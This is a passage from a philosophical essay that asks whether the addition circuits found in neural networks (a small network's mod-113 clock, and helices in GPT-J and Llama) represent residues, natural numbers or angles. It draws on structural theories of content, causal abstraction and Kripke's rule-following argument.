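The smaller circles make the information easier to read because they place consecutive numbers farther apart. 87 and 88 are only 3.6° apart on the period-100 circle, but they are 36° apart on the period-10 circle, 72° apart on the period-5 circle, and on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. Even the small circles are partly redundant, since the period-2 and period-5 circles together determine the last digit, by the Chinese remainder theorem, and the period-10 circle gives the same digit. For example, an odd number that leaves a remainder of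 2 when divided by 5 must end in 7.

Four circles are enough to identify an input from 0 to 99, but the sums of two such inputs run up to 198. Every possible sum except 99 differs by exactly 100 from another possible sum, so turning the circles alone would leave two candidate answers for 9,900 of the 10,000 questions. This is consistent with the patching experiment in which the circles alone did nearly as well as the full helix, because that experiment replaced only the state for the first number, which was always below 100.

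Llama's main addition neurons also have periods of 20 and 50, but these divide 100 too. This may help explain why Llama's answers in one patching experiment were sometimes exactly 100 too high.

A longer period could separate 30 from 130. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at how individual neurons in GPT-J raised and lowered the scores of the possible answers from 0 to 198, and found that these effects often had a period of 200. On a circle of period 200, 30 and 130 lie on opposite sides, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this helps the neurons separate answers below 100 from the rest.

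The evidence is weaker than it might seem, because the 199 possible answers cover just under one cycle of a wave with period 200. A steady slope across that range would also register as a wave with a period of about 200. GPT-J's final scores do slope downward, which favors smaller answers. The neurons' effects may come from a slope, a step at 100 or a true circle, and these would behave differently for answers above 198.

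### How precise would the line have to be?

The helix's linear term could also separate 30 from 130. In the helix formula, this term keeps growing with the number, so no two numbers have the same state. With unlimited precision, the helix would match the natural numbers, however large they get.

Real networks have limited precision. A state in GPT-J is a list of 4,096 numbers. If a computer stores each in 16 bits, there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states. That number is finite, so the states can't meet all three conditions for endless counting.

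The practical limit is far lower, because a network has to distinguish neighboring numbers despite errors in their positions. Fitting more numbers on a line of fixed length shrinks the gaps between them, until the errors are larger than the gaps.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how well addition works using only GPT-J's line. They took the model's states for the numbers from 0 to 99 after its first layer, kept the 50 directions with the most variation, and fitted a straight line. The fit had an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. They added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on the line, and counted a sum as correct if the result landed closest to the position of the right answer. For sums below 100, this method got fewer than 20% right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%.

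An R² of 0.997 is a good fit but too imprecise for reliable addition, because it leaves 0.3% of the variance unexplained. For numbers spread evenly from 0 to 99, the typical error in each number's position is about 1.6. Adding two numbers raises the typical error to about 2.2, but the answer is right only if the error is below 0.5. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 18% of the sums will be right. To get 80% right, the line would need an R² of about 0.9999.

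The same line would be useful if the circles supplied the last digit. The remaining candidates would then be 10 apart, so only an error of more than 5 would give a wrong answer. With a typical error of 2.2, this would happen in about 2.5% of sums. If the circles supplied the last two digits, the candidates would be 100 apart, and even a much less accurate line would be enough to identify the right one.

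Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that language models use circles to protect against imprecise states. They compare this to adding with decimal digits instead of reading lengths off a slide rule. They call the test preliminary, and it used only GPT-J's line after the first layer. A later layer might hold a more precise line.

### Addition on a limited range

Limited precision thus restricts the helix to a finite initial segment of the natural numbers, meaning those from 0 up to some limit. Addition on such a segment is partial, or defined for only some pairs of natural numbers. For the segment from 0 to 99, it is defined only for the 10,000 pairs in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test.

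A small case shows which number systems match a partial addition. Here are all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 3:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

This table is the same for ordinary addition and addition modulo 7, because no sum in it reaches 7 and wraps around. The two kinds of addition first differ at 3 + 4, which is outside the table. Addition modulo 6 does not match the table, because it gives 0 for both 3 + 3 and 0 + 0, which have different sums in ordinary addition.

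Mathematicians call this kind of match a Freiman isomorphism, after Gregory Freiman. It is a one-to-one matching between two sets of numbers. Write a′ for the partner of a, and likewise for b, c and d. Then the matching has to satisfy this condition for all a, b, c and d in the set:

a + b = c + d exactly when a′ + b′ = c′ + d′

The sums don't have to belong to the sets. This makes the definition suitable for partial addition, where the sum of two numbers is often out of range. It also makes the match looser than an ordinary isomorphism, and the match doesn't determine which number is 0. For example, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 match 10, 13, 16 and 19 because both lists are equally spaced. 1 + 2 equals 0 + 3, and likewise 13 + 16 equals 10 + 19.

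*Structure of Set Addition*, a chapter from a textbook by Yufei Zhao, proves that any set of integers matches its residues if its largest and smallest numbers differ by less than half the modulus. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the difference is 99, so any modulus of 199 or more works.

If two sums are equal as integers, they leave the same remainder under any modulus. Conversely, if two sums leave the same remainder modulo 199, they differ by a multiple of 199. All the sums lie between 0 and 198, so that multiple must be 0, and the sums are equal. A modulus of 198 is too small, because 99 + 99 and 0 + 0 would leave the same remainder.

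The same result appears in Mathlib's *Freiman homomorphisms*, part of a large library of computer-checked mathematics, under the name "no wrap-around principle".

A cycle of at least 199 numbers, a counter that gets stuck at 198, and a system that stops at 198 all give the right sums for any two numbers from 0 to 99. You can't distinguish any of them from the natural numbers without a sum greater than 198.

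The rule also applies to the small network. When both inputs are between 0 and 56, their sum is at most 112. If Nanda and colleagues had tested their network only on those inputs, its answers would have matched those of a network that had learned ordinary addition.

Longer sums can exclude some of the cycles. Addition modulo 199 gives the correct answer for every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, but it gives 0 for 99 + 99 + 1 instead of 199. A cycle needs at least 298 positions to handle all sums of three such numbers, since the largest is 297, and at least 397 to handle sums of four. But any finite list of sums has a largest total, and addition modulo any number above that total gives the same answers as ordinary addition.

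## Does a match in structure settle what the states represent?

The 113 positions on the small network's clock combine exactly as the residues modulo 113 do. No finite set of states matches all the natural numbers in this way. These two facts suggest a short argument:

1. A state represents whatever it corresponds to in a system with the same structure.
2. The clock has the same structure as addition modulo 113, and a different structure from addition on the natural numbers.
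3. So the clock's states represent residues modulo 113 and not natural numbers.

The argument starts from a simple form of the structural theory of content, which treats representations as something like maps. A street map represents a city because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. According to Artiga (2026), the theory appeals to people partly because it addresses the complaint that theories of representation count too many things as representations. Requiring a structural match rules out mere detectors, such as a smoke alarm, which responds to smoke but contains no model of the fire.

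### Gaps in the argument

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the residues aren't the only system that the clock matches. The clock also matches multiplication of the powers of 4 modulo 227, which run through 113 values before they repeat, just as the cycle of 112 positions matches a multiplication. In this match, position 2 stands for 4² = 16 and position 3 for 4³ = 64. Position 5 stands for 116, the remainder when 4⁵ = 1,024 is divided by 227, so the clock's 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 16 × 64 = 116 modulo 227. If states represent everything they match, position 5 represents the residue 5, the number 116 and much else. If they represent only one of these, something besides the match has to determine which one.

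Whether the clock matches the natural numbers depends on how strict a match must be. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, explains that some philosophers have replaced isomorphism with homomorphism, a looser match that preserves structure but can map several elements to the same one. Taking remainders is a homomorphism from the natural numbers to the clock. It sends 17, 130 and 243 to the same position and still preserves addition.

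In the other direction, from positions to natural numbers, the only homomorphism sends every position to 0. Suppose position 1 stood for a single natural number n. Adding 113 copies of position 1 gives position 0, so 113 × n would have to be 0, and n could only be 0. If the match has to cover every sum, then, a position can stand for a whole family of natural numbers but not for one of them. Mathematicians often define the residue 17 as such a family (17, 130, 243 and so on), so the looser standard still matches positions to residues.

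Under the strict standard, a pocket calculator wouldn't represent the natural numbers either, because it has finitely many states. Anyone who thinks it does must accept a partial match or treat the calculator as if it had no limits. The argument helps even less with the helix, because a finite stretch of the natural numbers has the same partial addition as a stretch of any long enough cycle.

### Cummins's adding machine

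Numbers are not parts of machines, so it isn't obvious how a machine can add them. In *Interpretational Semantics* (1989), the philosopher Robert Cummins explains this with an ordinary adding machine. The machine itself only turns sequences of button presses into displays. Call this function g. The machine adds because there is a way to assign numbers to the presses and displays that lines g up with addition:

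g(x) = y exactly when the numbers assigned to x add up to the number assigned to y

Pressing 2, plus, 3 and equals on a calculator causes it to display "5", which is the sum of 2 and 3. Cummins calls this the Tower Bridge picture, after the bridge in London, with the causal steps on the lower span and the arithmetic on the upper one.

Cummins holds that a match in structure is enough for a machine to represent numbers, whatever labels are printed on it. If someone crossed the display's wires so that "8" appeared wherever "5" should, "8" would stand for five in the machine, whatever it meant to the person reading it. An archaeologist who dug up an unlabeled adding machine would have to work out what its states represented by finding an assignment of numbers to states that made it add.

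The small network has such an assignment. If its inputs and outputs stand for residues, all its answers are correct for addition modulo 113, but if they stand for natural numbers, only about half are correct for ordinary addition. Cummins holds that simulation comes in degrees and is always relative to a target, so he wouldn't ask which assignment is the true one. Galileo used geometrical figures to represent times and distances. The figures follow the laws of geometry perfectly and the laws of mechanics only roughly, but they can represent both. Similarly, the network represents residues perfectly relative to modular addition and natural numbers badly relative to ordinary addition, so 17 is a mistaken answer to 60 + 70 if the target is ordinary addition but not if it is modular addition.

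Cummins thinks this relativity does no harm, because we can still explain how a machine adds even if it also simulates other functions. But he can't accept every assignment. Suppose someone claims that an adding machine multiplies, and reads the display "4" as 4 after 2 + 2 but as 3 after 1 + 3. Both readings are correct products, but the reader gets them by multiplying the inputs, not from the display. Cummins therefore requires a "direct" interpretation, in which the system does the computing rather than the interpreter, though he admits that he can't define directness. He also notes that isomorphism isn't enough, since x + y is isomorphic to 2π(x + y) and a plain adding machine computes only the first.

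Even without a definition, this requirement rules out one defense of the small network as an ordinary adder. The defense reads the network's answer 17 as 17 after 8 + 9 and as 130 after 60 + 70, so that every pair comes out right as ordinary addition. But the network gives the same answer both times, so the reader has to work out whether the inputs add up to more than 112. A reader of the helix doesn't have to do this, as long as the line or a longer period gives 30 and 130 different states.

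### Egan's two kinds of content

The philosopher Frances Egan starts from a similar definition in *How to Think about Mental Content*. A physical system computes addition if its states can be mapped to numbers so that the states for n and m cause the state for n + m. *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2018) splits this mapping into a realization function, which groups physical states into vehicles, and an interpretation function, which gives each vehicle a content. For the clock, the realization function would group many slightly different activation vectors into 113 positions, and the interpretation function would pair each position with a residue.

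Egan's account is called function-theoretic because it identifies a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes. One of her examples is a filter in early vision that smooths an image and measures how sharply its brightness changes. The filter would compute the same function in an ear, or in a world where light behaved differently, so its inputs and outputs would have the same mathematical content. When vision scientists say that the filter's states represent light intensities, they add what Egan calls cognitive content, which depends on what the filter does for the organism.

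She thinks mathematical content is essential to a computational theory, because to describe a mechanism as computing a function is to take its inputs and outputs to represent the function's arguments and values. But she doesn't think any physical relation ties the states to numbers. Theories that base content on causes can't supply one, since numbers don't cause anything. She justifies mathematical content on the practical ground that scientists describe mechanisms using functions they already understand well. She treats cognitive content as a gloss added to the theory to connect the computation to the ability it explains.

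Addition modulo 113 is in the toolbox, and the small network computes it on every input, so residues are the obvious choice for its mathematical content. If a warehouse used the network to add 60 crates and 70 crates, it would output 17, which is the correct modular sum but the wrong number of crates. Egan can accept that the network would compute correctly and still misrepresent the number of crates, because she holds that a device misrepresents when its usual computation fails to accomplish the cognitive task. The actual network has no such task. But Llama uses its sums in answers about prices, ages and quantities, and natural numbers connect the computation to those uses.

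Oron Shagrir objects in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that something has to determine the mathematical content too. He describes an electrical gate whose output is high when at least one of its two inputs is high. The gate computes OR if high voltage means "true", but AND if low voltage does, because its output is low only when both inputs are low. In a robot arm where high voltage signals pressure, the gate's output would indicate pressure on the left or the right side. In an arm where low voltage signals pressure, it would indicate pressure on both sides. Since the gate is the same in both arms, the difference must lie outside it. Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent in the arm determines which mathematical function the gate computes. Egan instead puts the mathematics first and treats the cognitive content as a gloss. Clock circuits are as ambiguous as the gate, since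 the same turns can add modulo 112 or multiply modulo 113.

Another dispute is whether cognitive content is explanatory or only a gloss that makes an explanation easier to follow. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues that it is explanatory in parts of neuroscience. If that also holds for language models, the quantities that Llama's sums are about could help explain its behavior.

### Too many matches

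The most general objection to structural theories is that matches are too easy to find. Morgan notes that the pattern of connections on a New York subway map may also match the connections among some neurons in a reader's brain, but the map doesn't represent those neurons. A match also holds in both directions, so the residues match the clock just as the clock matches the residues, and the clock also matches itself. Morgan traces this point to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued that resemblance and representation have different logical properties.

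If any match in structure were enough, a heap of 113 pebbles would represent addition modulo 113 as well as the clock does. Someone could number the pebbles from 0 to 112 and define the "sum" of two pebbles as the pebble whose number is the modular sum of theirs. The pebbles would then match addition modulo 113 perfectly, but only because the person who numbered them had done all the arithmetic.

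One way to exclude the pebbles is to count only relations that the system uses. The angles on the clock affect the network's answers, but a pebble's "sum" with another pebble has no effect on either. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, give four conditions for a structural representation. It must match something relevant to the task, guide behavior through that match, and be usable "offline", away from the thing it represents, and the system must be able to detect errors in it. Their standard example is a rat's map of its surroundings, because the rat can plan a route with the map and revise the map after a failure.

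The small network's circles match the residues and guide its answers, but once trained, it has no way to detect a wrong answer. During training, an outside procedure compared its answers with the correct ones and adjusted its weights. Whether the circles meet the error condition therefore depends on whether that procedure counts as part of the system. Even if they fail the condition, they might still represent something, since Lee and Calder allow for other kinds of representation.

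The psychologist C. Randy Gallistel adds the causal condition, which Morgan discusses, that the thing represented must help to create and sustain the match. Residues can't shape a network the way a maze can shape a rat's map of it, so a defender would have to apply the condition to numerals or collections of objects instead. Even then, restricting the match to relations that the system uses doesn't separate the residues from the multiplication modulo 227, because the network uses the same turns on either description.

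The network's inputs and outputs can distinguish some of these interpretations. If the input for 2 stands for the residue 2, it doesn't stand for 16, which rules out the multiplication reading and the relabellings of the clock. But "60" labels both the natural number 60 and the residue 60, so the labels can't distinguish those two. Cummins would also object that a label shows only what a state means to its users. Llama's inputs are more than labels, because they are numerals that people use in text. In that text, people mostly use 130 as a larger number than 30, which fits the natural numbers but has no counterpart on a cycle of 100.

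We can also choose between modular arithmetic and the natural numbers by looking at how the small network was trained. If its states represented natural numbers, training would have rewarded a wrong answer for every pair whose sum exceeds 112.

Cummins objects to using selection in this way. If two interpretations are isomorphic, whatever selects for one also selects for the other. He imagines a trash-collecting robot that would do equally well whether it "thinks" about the objects around it or about a set of numbers with the same structure. Likewise, rewarding the network for adding modulo 113 also rewards it for multiplying modulo 227, with the answers renamed. But the objection applies only to isomorphic interpretations. Ordinary and modular addition are not isomorphic, and the small network's training treated them differently. This is a good reason to prefer residues over natural numbers,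 even if it doesn't favor residues over other systems with the same structure.

Llama was trained on ordinary text, which presumably contains many sums above 198. Those sums would count against a modulus of 199, but not against a large enough one.

### Causal abstraction

The idea of "using" a structure needs a more exact definition. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, supply one with causal abstraction, a theory of when a detailed system implements a simpler algorithm. The algorithm takes the form of a causal model, a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. A model of the clock could have two inputs, A and B, and a variable S that equals A + B modulo 113. A translation then connects the network's states to the values of these variables. The network implements the model if interventions on the two always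 agree:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the model, τ is the translation, i is a change to the network's states, and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the model's variables. Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as making the corresponding change in the model and running it.

Patching can test this. Inserting the state for the sum 8 + 10 into a run on 60 + 70 corresponds to setting S to 18 in the model, so the network should output 18.

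The theory can distinguish between two algorithms even if they always give the same answers. One algorithm for the small network's task computes the modular sum directly. Another first computes the ordinary total, from 0 to 224, and then takes the remainder after division by 113. Only the second needs different internal states for 17 and 130. On an ideal clock, 8 + 9 and 60 + 70 end at the same point, so no translation can recover from that point whether the total was 17 or 130. If the network's state for the sum works like this, S is the modular sum.

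However, the result depends on which translations are allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that with no limits on the translation, any network implements any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs lead to different internal states.

A translation can extract information that the pizza method does not use. With 113 positions, no two points are exactly opposite, so every pair has its own average. A complicated enough translation could recover the inputs 60 and 70 from their average and give their total as 130. The later steps of the pizza method do not use the difference between 130 and 17.

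Sutter and colleagues also found such translations in practice. They tested whether language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, implemented an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something. With flexible translations, the models matched the algorithm perfectly. Allowing only linear translations avoids the problem, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require translations to be linear. The restriction suits circles fairly well, because a linear translation can isolate the plane in which a circle lies, and a simple second step can convert the angle into a number.

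Geiger and colleagues accept that a network may implement many algorithms in this minimal sense. They argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do with new inputs, and contrived translations are unlikely to help with that. Williams and colleagues similarly doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and would judge a division by how well it helps researchers predict the network's behavior and intervene on it.

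An algorithm that fits a network imperfectly can be more useful for prediction than one that fits it exactly. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows a simple algorithm except for one wrong answer. A more complicated algorithm that includes the exception fits the network exactly, but under that algorithm the answer is no longer a mistake. The same choice arises with GPT-J, which gets many sums wrong. Ordinary addition is simple but doesn't fit the errors, while an algorithm that included every error would count them all as correct. The choice doesn't arise for the small network, because modular addition is simple and fits it exactly.

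Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already represent something, and then ask what the states between them represent. Causal abstraction doesn't determine what the inputs and outputs themselves represent. If the inputs stand for residues, S stands for their modular sum, but if they stand for angles, S stands for a turn.

### Do the states represent angles?

Perhaps the circuit's states represent angles, and the numbers are only the researchers' way of describing the circuit. Rotations by multiples of 3.19° match the clock's structure as exactly as residues do, and the network computes with sines and cosines. This reading would also explain why the same kind of circuit can add in one network and multiply in another.

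A state can have an angle without representing it. The hour hand of a wall clock is 90° from the top when it represents three o'clock. The claim that states represent angles is harder to defend for the small network because it uses several circles. The answer 17 is at 38.2° on the circle with frequency 14 and at 95.6° on the circle with frequency 35. The network adds the scores from these circles, which makes sense because both angles correspond to 17. A defender could treat all the circles together as one complicated rotation, repeated 17 times, but this description uses the number again. For the helix, the claim also leaves out the line, which has no angle.

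A more radical view does without represented objects. Egan discusses Noam Chomsky's claim that scientists who speak of a "representation of a cube" are only naming a kind of internal state. On this view, "the 17 state" would be just a label, like "the left-hand switch". Egan objects that too many internal states would then count as representations. She also argues that a theory needs represented objects to connect a mechanism with the ability it explains. The small network's ability is to give correct modular sums, and a list of its turning states leaves out the fact that the sums are correct.

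### Is there a single right answer?

The remaining possibility is that the content is indeterminate, and no fact decides between the candidates. Egan's example is the state that makes a frog flick its tongue at a fly. It could represent a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks the choice depends on what a scientist wants to explain. Someone studying the frog's place in its environment may prefer "fly", and someone studying its eyes may prefer "small dark moving thing". In a Brains Blog precis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, she describes content attribution as always pragmatic.

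Morgan criticizes a related proposal by the philosopher William Ramsey, who holds that the ability under study determines what an internal map represents. Ramsey's proposal seems to imply that rats' maps had no definite content until scientists began to study rats. Egan can accept that consequence more easily than most, since she thinks the computation explains the rat's success without the gloss.

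Indeterminacy matters little when the candidate structures are isomorphic, because the same answers count as mistakes under each. If the small network answered 40 to 60 + 70, it would be wrong about the residue, the turn and the product modulo 227. Indeterminacy between ordinary and modular addition matters more, because no fact would then decide whether 17 is a mistaken answer to 60 + 70.

The theories lead to these readings of the two cases:

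| What determines content | Clock modulo 113 | Helix |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphism alone | Residues, turns and products modulo 227, because all match exactly | Many finite systems, but not all the natural numbers, which no finite set of states matches |
| Simulation of a target | Residues perfectly and natural numbers poorly, depending on the target | Natural numbers or a large cycle, because both fit the tested sums |
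| The function-theoretic account | Residues, because the network computes a familiar function of them | Natural numbers, because they connect the sums to everyday quantities |
| Relations the system uses | Any system with the clock's structure, because all involve the same turns | Numbers up to a limit or part of a large cycle, because both involve the same states |
| Inputs and outputs | Residues or the numbers 0 to 112, because both have the same labels | Natural numbers, because people use the numerals for them |
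| Training | Residues, because training rewarded wrapped answers | Natural numbers over small cycles, because text contains larger sums |
| Causal abstraction with linear translations | Modular sums if the inputs are residues, because 17 and 130 share a state | Ordinary sums within a range, if totals such as 30 and 130 have different states |
| Angles | Turns, because the network computes with sines and cosines | Turns for the circles only, because the line has no angle |
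| Indeterminacy | No single content among isomorphic candidates, because they agree on every mistake | No choice between natural numbers and a large cycle, because the tested sums fit both |

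## Can a finite device compute addition on all the natural numbers?

Any finite set of sums is consistent with both ordinary addition and addition modulo a large enough number. This applies to people as well as Llama, because nobody has worked out more than finitely many sums. In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a person is adding rather than doing something else that has matched addition so far. He then asked the same question about machines.

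### Quus

Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A skeptic then suggests that the person's "plus" has always stood for a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If the skeptic is right, the answer that fits the person's past use of "plus" is 5. Every sum the person has worked out fits quus as well as it fits addition. Remembering the thought "I mean plus" doesn't rule out quus, because the skeptic can ask what "plus" meant in that thought. The argument also applies to people who have added numbers above 57. Feser (2012) points out in *Kripke contra computationalism* that everyone has some limit beyond which they have never calculated, and the skeptic can move the threshold there.

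By coincidence, the same problem arises for the small network at the same threshold. When both inputs are below 57, addition, quus and addition modulo 113 all agree. For 68 + 57, they give 125, 5 and 12. Unlike quus, which nobody would propose except to make Kripke's point, addition modulo 113 is ordinary mathematics, and a circle is a natural way to compute it.

### Kripke's argument about machines

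In a 1984 lecture in Austria, Kripke denied that a machine is better off than a person, even though an engineer can open it and look. Burgess's *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016) reconstructs the lecture from a transcript. Its subject was functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a running program, which can run on many kinds of hardware. Functionalists have to explain, for example, what makes a program in someone's brain a program for multiplying.

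A brain has bounded storage, and no program on a device with bounded storage can multiply every pair of numbers. So the obvious explanation, that the program does this, cannot be right.

A functionalist could appeal instead to a Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited storage. Kripke replied that a Turing machine is an abstract program, and that every physical device running it is imperfect. The device will sometimes malfunction and will eventually break down for good, so its actual outputs also fit functions other than multiplication. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers below some enormous N and 0 otherwise. He suggests that N be a power of 10 safely greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Encryption software multiplies numbers with hundreds of digits, so N may have to be larger, perhaps a number with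 more digits than there are particles, but the argument works equally well with a larger N.

The functionalist then replies that the device would give the product if it didn't malfunction. Burgess considers Kripke's response the most important point in the lecture. A device malfunctions when it doesn't do what it is supposed to do, and physics can describe a jammed gear but has no notion of what the gear is supposed to do. A machine that outputs 0 for huge inputs is malfunctioning if it is a multiplier but working correctly if it is a nultiplier. We can't choose between these descriptions without already knowing which function the machine computes.

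Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, presents the problem of determining what a machine computes as circular. We have to idealize the machine's behavior by setting its breakdowns aside, but we can't tell which events are breakdowns without already knowing what it computes.

A reader's comment on Feser's post gives the example of a pocket calculator that displays "Error" for results above 10⁹⁹. The calculator may be adding and failing when the result is too large, or it may be correctly computing a different function, one that gives the sum up to 10⁹⁹ and "Error" above that.

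With a calculator, we can ask the manufacturer. Kripke's argument is about objects that have no designer to ask, such as brains.

### Normal operation and ideal conditions

Cummins's and Egan's definitions of an adding machine resemble the standard account of computing, which requires a device's physical changes to match the steps of a procedure. Schweizer traces a simple version of this account to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Stabler (1987) argues in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that "a very minor and natural elaboration" of the account is enough to answer Kripke without circularity.

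A natural elaboration requires the match only when the device is operating normally. Any such account risks Buechner's circle, since "normally" may just mean "as an adder should". A defender can avoid the circle by describing normal conditions in physical terms that don't mention addition, such as a steady power supply, a moderate temperature and no broken wires. The skeptic can still ask why those conditions count as normal, but engineers at least have reasons for choosing them that don't depend on which function the device computes.

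Counting only a device's normal operation helps with breakdowns more than with finite size. An 8-bit adder in perfect condition gives 0 for 255 + 1, so by this standard it adds modulo 256. To say that it computes ordinary addition, we have to describe what it would do with more memory.

Some philosophers give a related reply about people, holding that what someone means by "plus" depends on their dispositions, or how they would answer if asked. Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, explains why the simplest version fails. It would make a shrug the correct sum of numbers too long to take in, because a person asked to add them is disposed to shrug. It would also make people who are disposed to make a certain mistake right whenever they made it.

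The usual repair is to consider only how the person would answer in ideal conditions. Kripke objected that we can describe those conditions only as the ones in which the person gives the right sums, which makes the account circular. Guardo points out that Kripke never proved this and only said that a little experimentation would show it.

Guardo objects instead that the required dispositions don't exist. He draws on David Lewis's analysis, in which a disposition depends on properties the thing already has. A glass is fragile because of its own structure, even when packing protects it. C. B. Martin and John Heil use cases like the packed glass to defend dispositions against Kripke. They hold that a person's limits hide the disposition to add large numbers, much as packing hides fragility. But removing the packing leaves the glass unchanged, whereas a brain would have to be very different to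 hold numbers with a trillion digits.

A lack of space isn't what prevents the clock from doing larger sums. Adding a 114th position would shrink every step from 3.19° to 3.16° and change answers the network already gives. For example, the sum of 60 and 70 would be 16 instead of 17.

### Leaving the limits out

Podlaskowski (2012), in *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism*, proposes leaving a person's limits out of the account instead of imagining them gone. He calls this abstracting, as opposed to idealizing. A physicist idealizes by treating a pendulum's weight as a single point even though it has some size, and abstracts by not mentioning the pendulum's temperature.

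There are many ways to imagine a person with a better memory, and some of these imagined people might use quus instead of addition. Choosing one who adds would assume the conclusion. But there is only one way to leave memory out, so Podlaskowski concludes that a person means addition if the version of that person with memory left out is disposed to add.

This assumes that the ability to add is separate from the limits on memory. Podlaskowski considers the objection that a neural network's memory and abilities both depend on the same nodes and weights. He replies that research on mental arithmetic has found subsystems in people that can be studied separately from memory, and that simple artificial networks leave out too much of the brain to be a good guide to it. This reply may work for people, but the objection still holds for the small network. The same weights make it add and limit it to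 113 positions, so we can't set aside the limit without also setting aside the addition.

Burgess mentions another reply, from followers of Lewis, who hold that some functions are more natural than others. On this view, if a device's outputs roughly fit both addition and quus, it computes addition because addition is more natural. Burgess finds this hard to believe, and Kripke worried that any human measure of simplicity would need interpreting too. Even if the reply rules out quus and nultiplication, it does little to rule out modular addition, which is also natural and is simpler than ordinary addition to compute on a circle.

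### When returning to 0 is correct

Kripke's argument about finite size applies only to functions with more cases than the device can handle. Addition modulo 113 has no such extra cases, because the whole function is a table of 12,769 sums, and researchers can check every one. The equation 112 + 1 = 0 is a correct entry in that table and doesn't mean that the network has run out of numbers.

An 8-bit adder outputs 0 for 255 + 1, which is correct if its task is addition modulo 256 but wrong if its task is to count museum visitors.

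We know the small network's task because Nanda and colleagues trained it to give 0 for 112 + 1. Their record of the training tells us what the network was meant to compute, as a designer's statement of purpose would. Kripke could accept this, since he claims only that the physical device doesn't by itself settle which function it computes.

Part of the malfunction problem remains. If damage made the network output 40 for 60 + 70, a skeptic could say it was now correctly computing a function with one unusual entry. But the skeptic would be comparing two finite tables, neither of which is ordinary addition.

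Enlarging an adder only raises the number at which it wraps around, and even a 64-bit adder has such a limit. For a device meant to do ordinary addition, the better solution is to work through the numbers one digit at a time.

### Adding with one carry

Iowa State University's *Serial Adder and Arbiter Circuit*, a set of lecture slides, compares two electronic adders. The first takes in all the digits at once and can handle only as many as it has inputs for. The second, a serial adder, takes one pair of digits at a time, starting with the lowest, and can add numbers of any length. The serial adder is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. It needs only two states, one for a carry of 0 and one for a carry of 1.

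The slides use binary digits, but the method is the one that children learn for decimal numbers. Here is 478 + 367 = 845:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8 and 7 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 7 and 6 | 1 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 and 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Each step is a sum modulo 10 plus a carry. For digits a and b:

digit written = (a + b + carry in) mod 10

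carry out = 1 if a + b + carry in is at least 10, and 0 otherwise

A column totals at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is never more than 1. There are 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries, so a table with 200 entries is enough for every sum of two natural numbers. If one number is shorter, the machine treats its missing digits as zeros. It also reads a final pair of zeros to write any leftover carry, as in 999 + 1.

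After two columns, the machine has written 45 and holds a carry worth 100. These total 145, which is 78 + 67, the sum of the parts it has read. Every further column preserves this equality, so the answer is correct however long the numbers are.

A clock with ten positions can do the modular part of each step. In the ones column, turning 288° for 8 and then 252° for 7 ends at 180°, the position of 5. In later columns, a carry from the previous column adds another 36°.

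The position on the circle doesn't show whether a sum has made a full turn, which is what the carry records. Both 2 + 3 and 8 + 7 end at 5, so another part of the system has to work out the carry. In the ones column, it can compare the result with either input. For 8 + 7, the result 5 is less than 8, so the sum must have wrapped around.

A machine with two states can't match the natural numbers one to one, and it still fails the conditions for endless counting. But it can add any two of them, because the numbers are stored outside it, on paper or elsewhere, and it never has to hold an entire number. A real adder will eventually run out of storage or wear out, but the adding circuit doesn't have to grow as the numbers get longer.

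Burgess reports that Kripke's lecture explained how finite automata can add and why they can't multiply. That difference may be why the lecture's main example was multiplication.

### Does the carry answer the skeptic?

Neil Tennant and Simon Blackburn had used a similar idea to defend the view that meaning depends on dispositions. As Podlaskowski explains, Tennant thinks that requiring someone to be able to add every pair of numbers is too demanding, and that it is enough if they can do any short stretch of a sum, such as adding 7 and 5, writing 2 and carrying 1. One small table covers all the single-digit sums.

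Podlaskowski objects that the person must also work through the columns in the right order. Nobody could do that for a sum too long to finish in a lifetime, and someone whose attention wandered would lose their place. He calls this the combination problem, and his abstracted agent is meant to solve it. The problem is less serious for a serial adder, because its digits arrive in order and it follows the same rules in every column.

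The serial adder has only two states, which also rules out some alternatives to addition. For example, it can't be computing a function that matches addition in the first 100 columns but gives 0 in every later column. A machine for that function would have to count columns, which takes at least 101 states.

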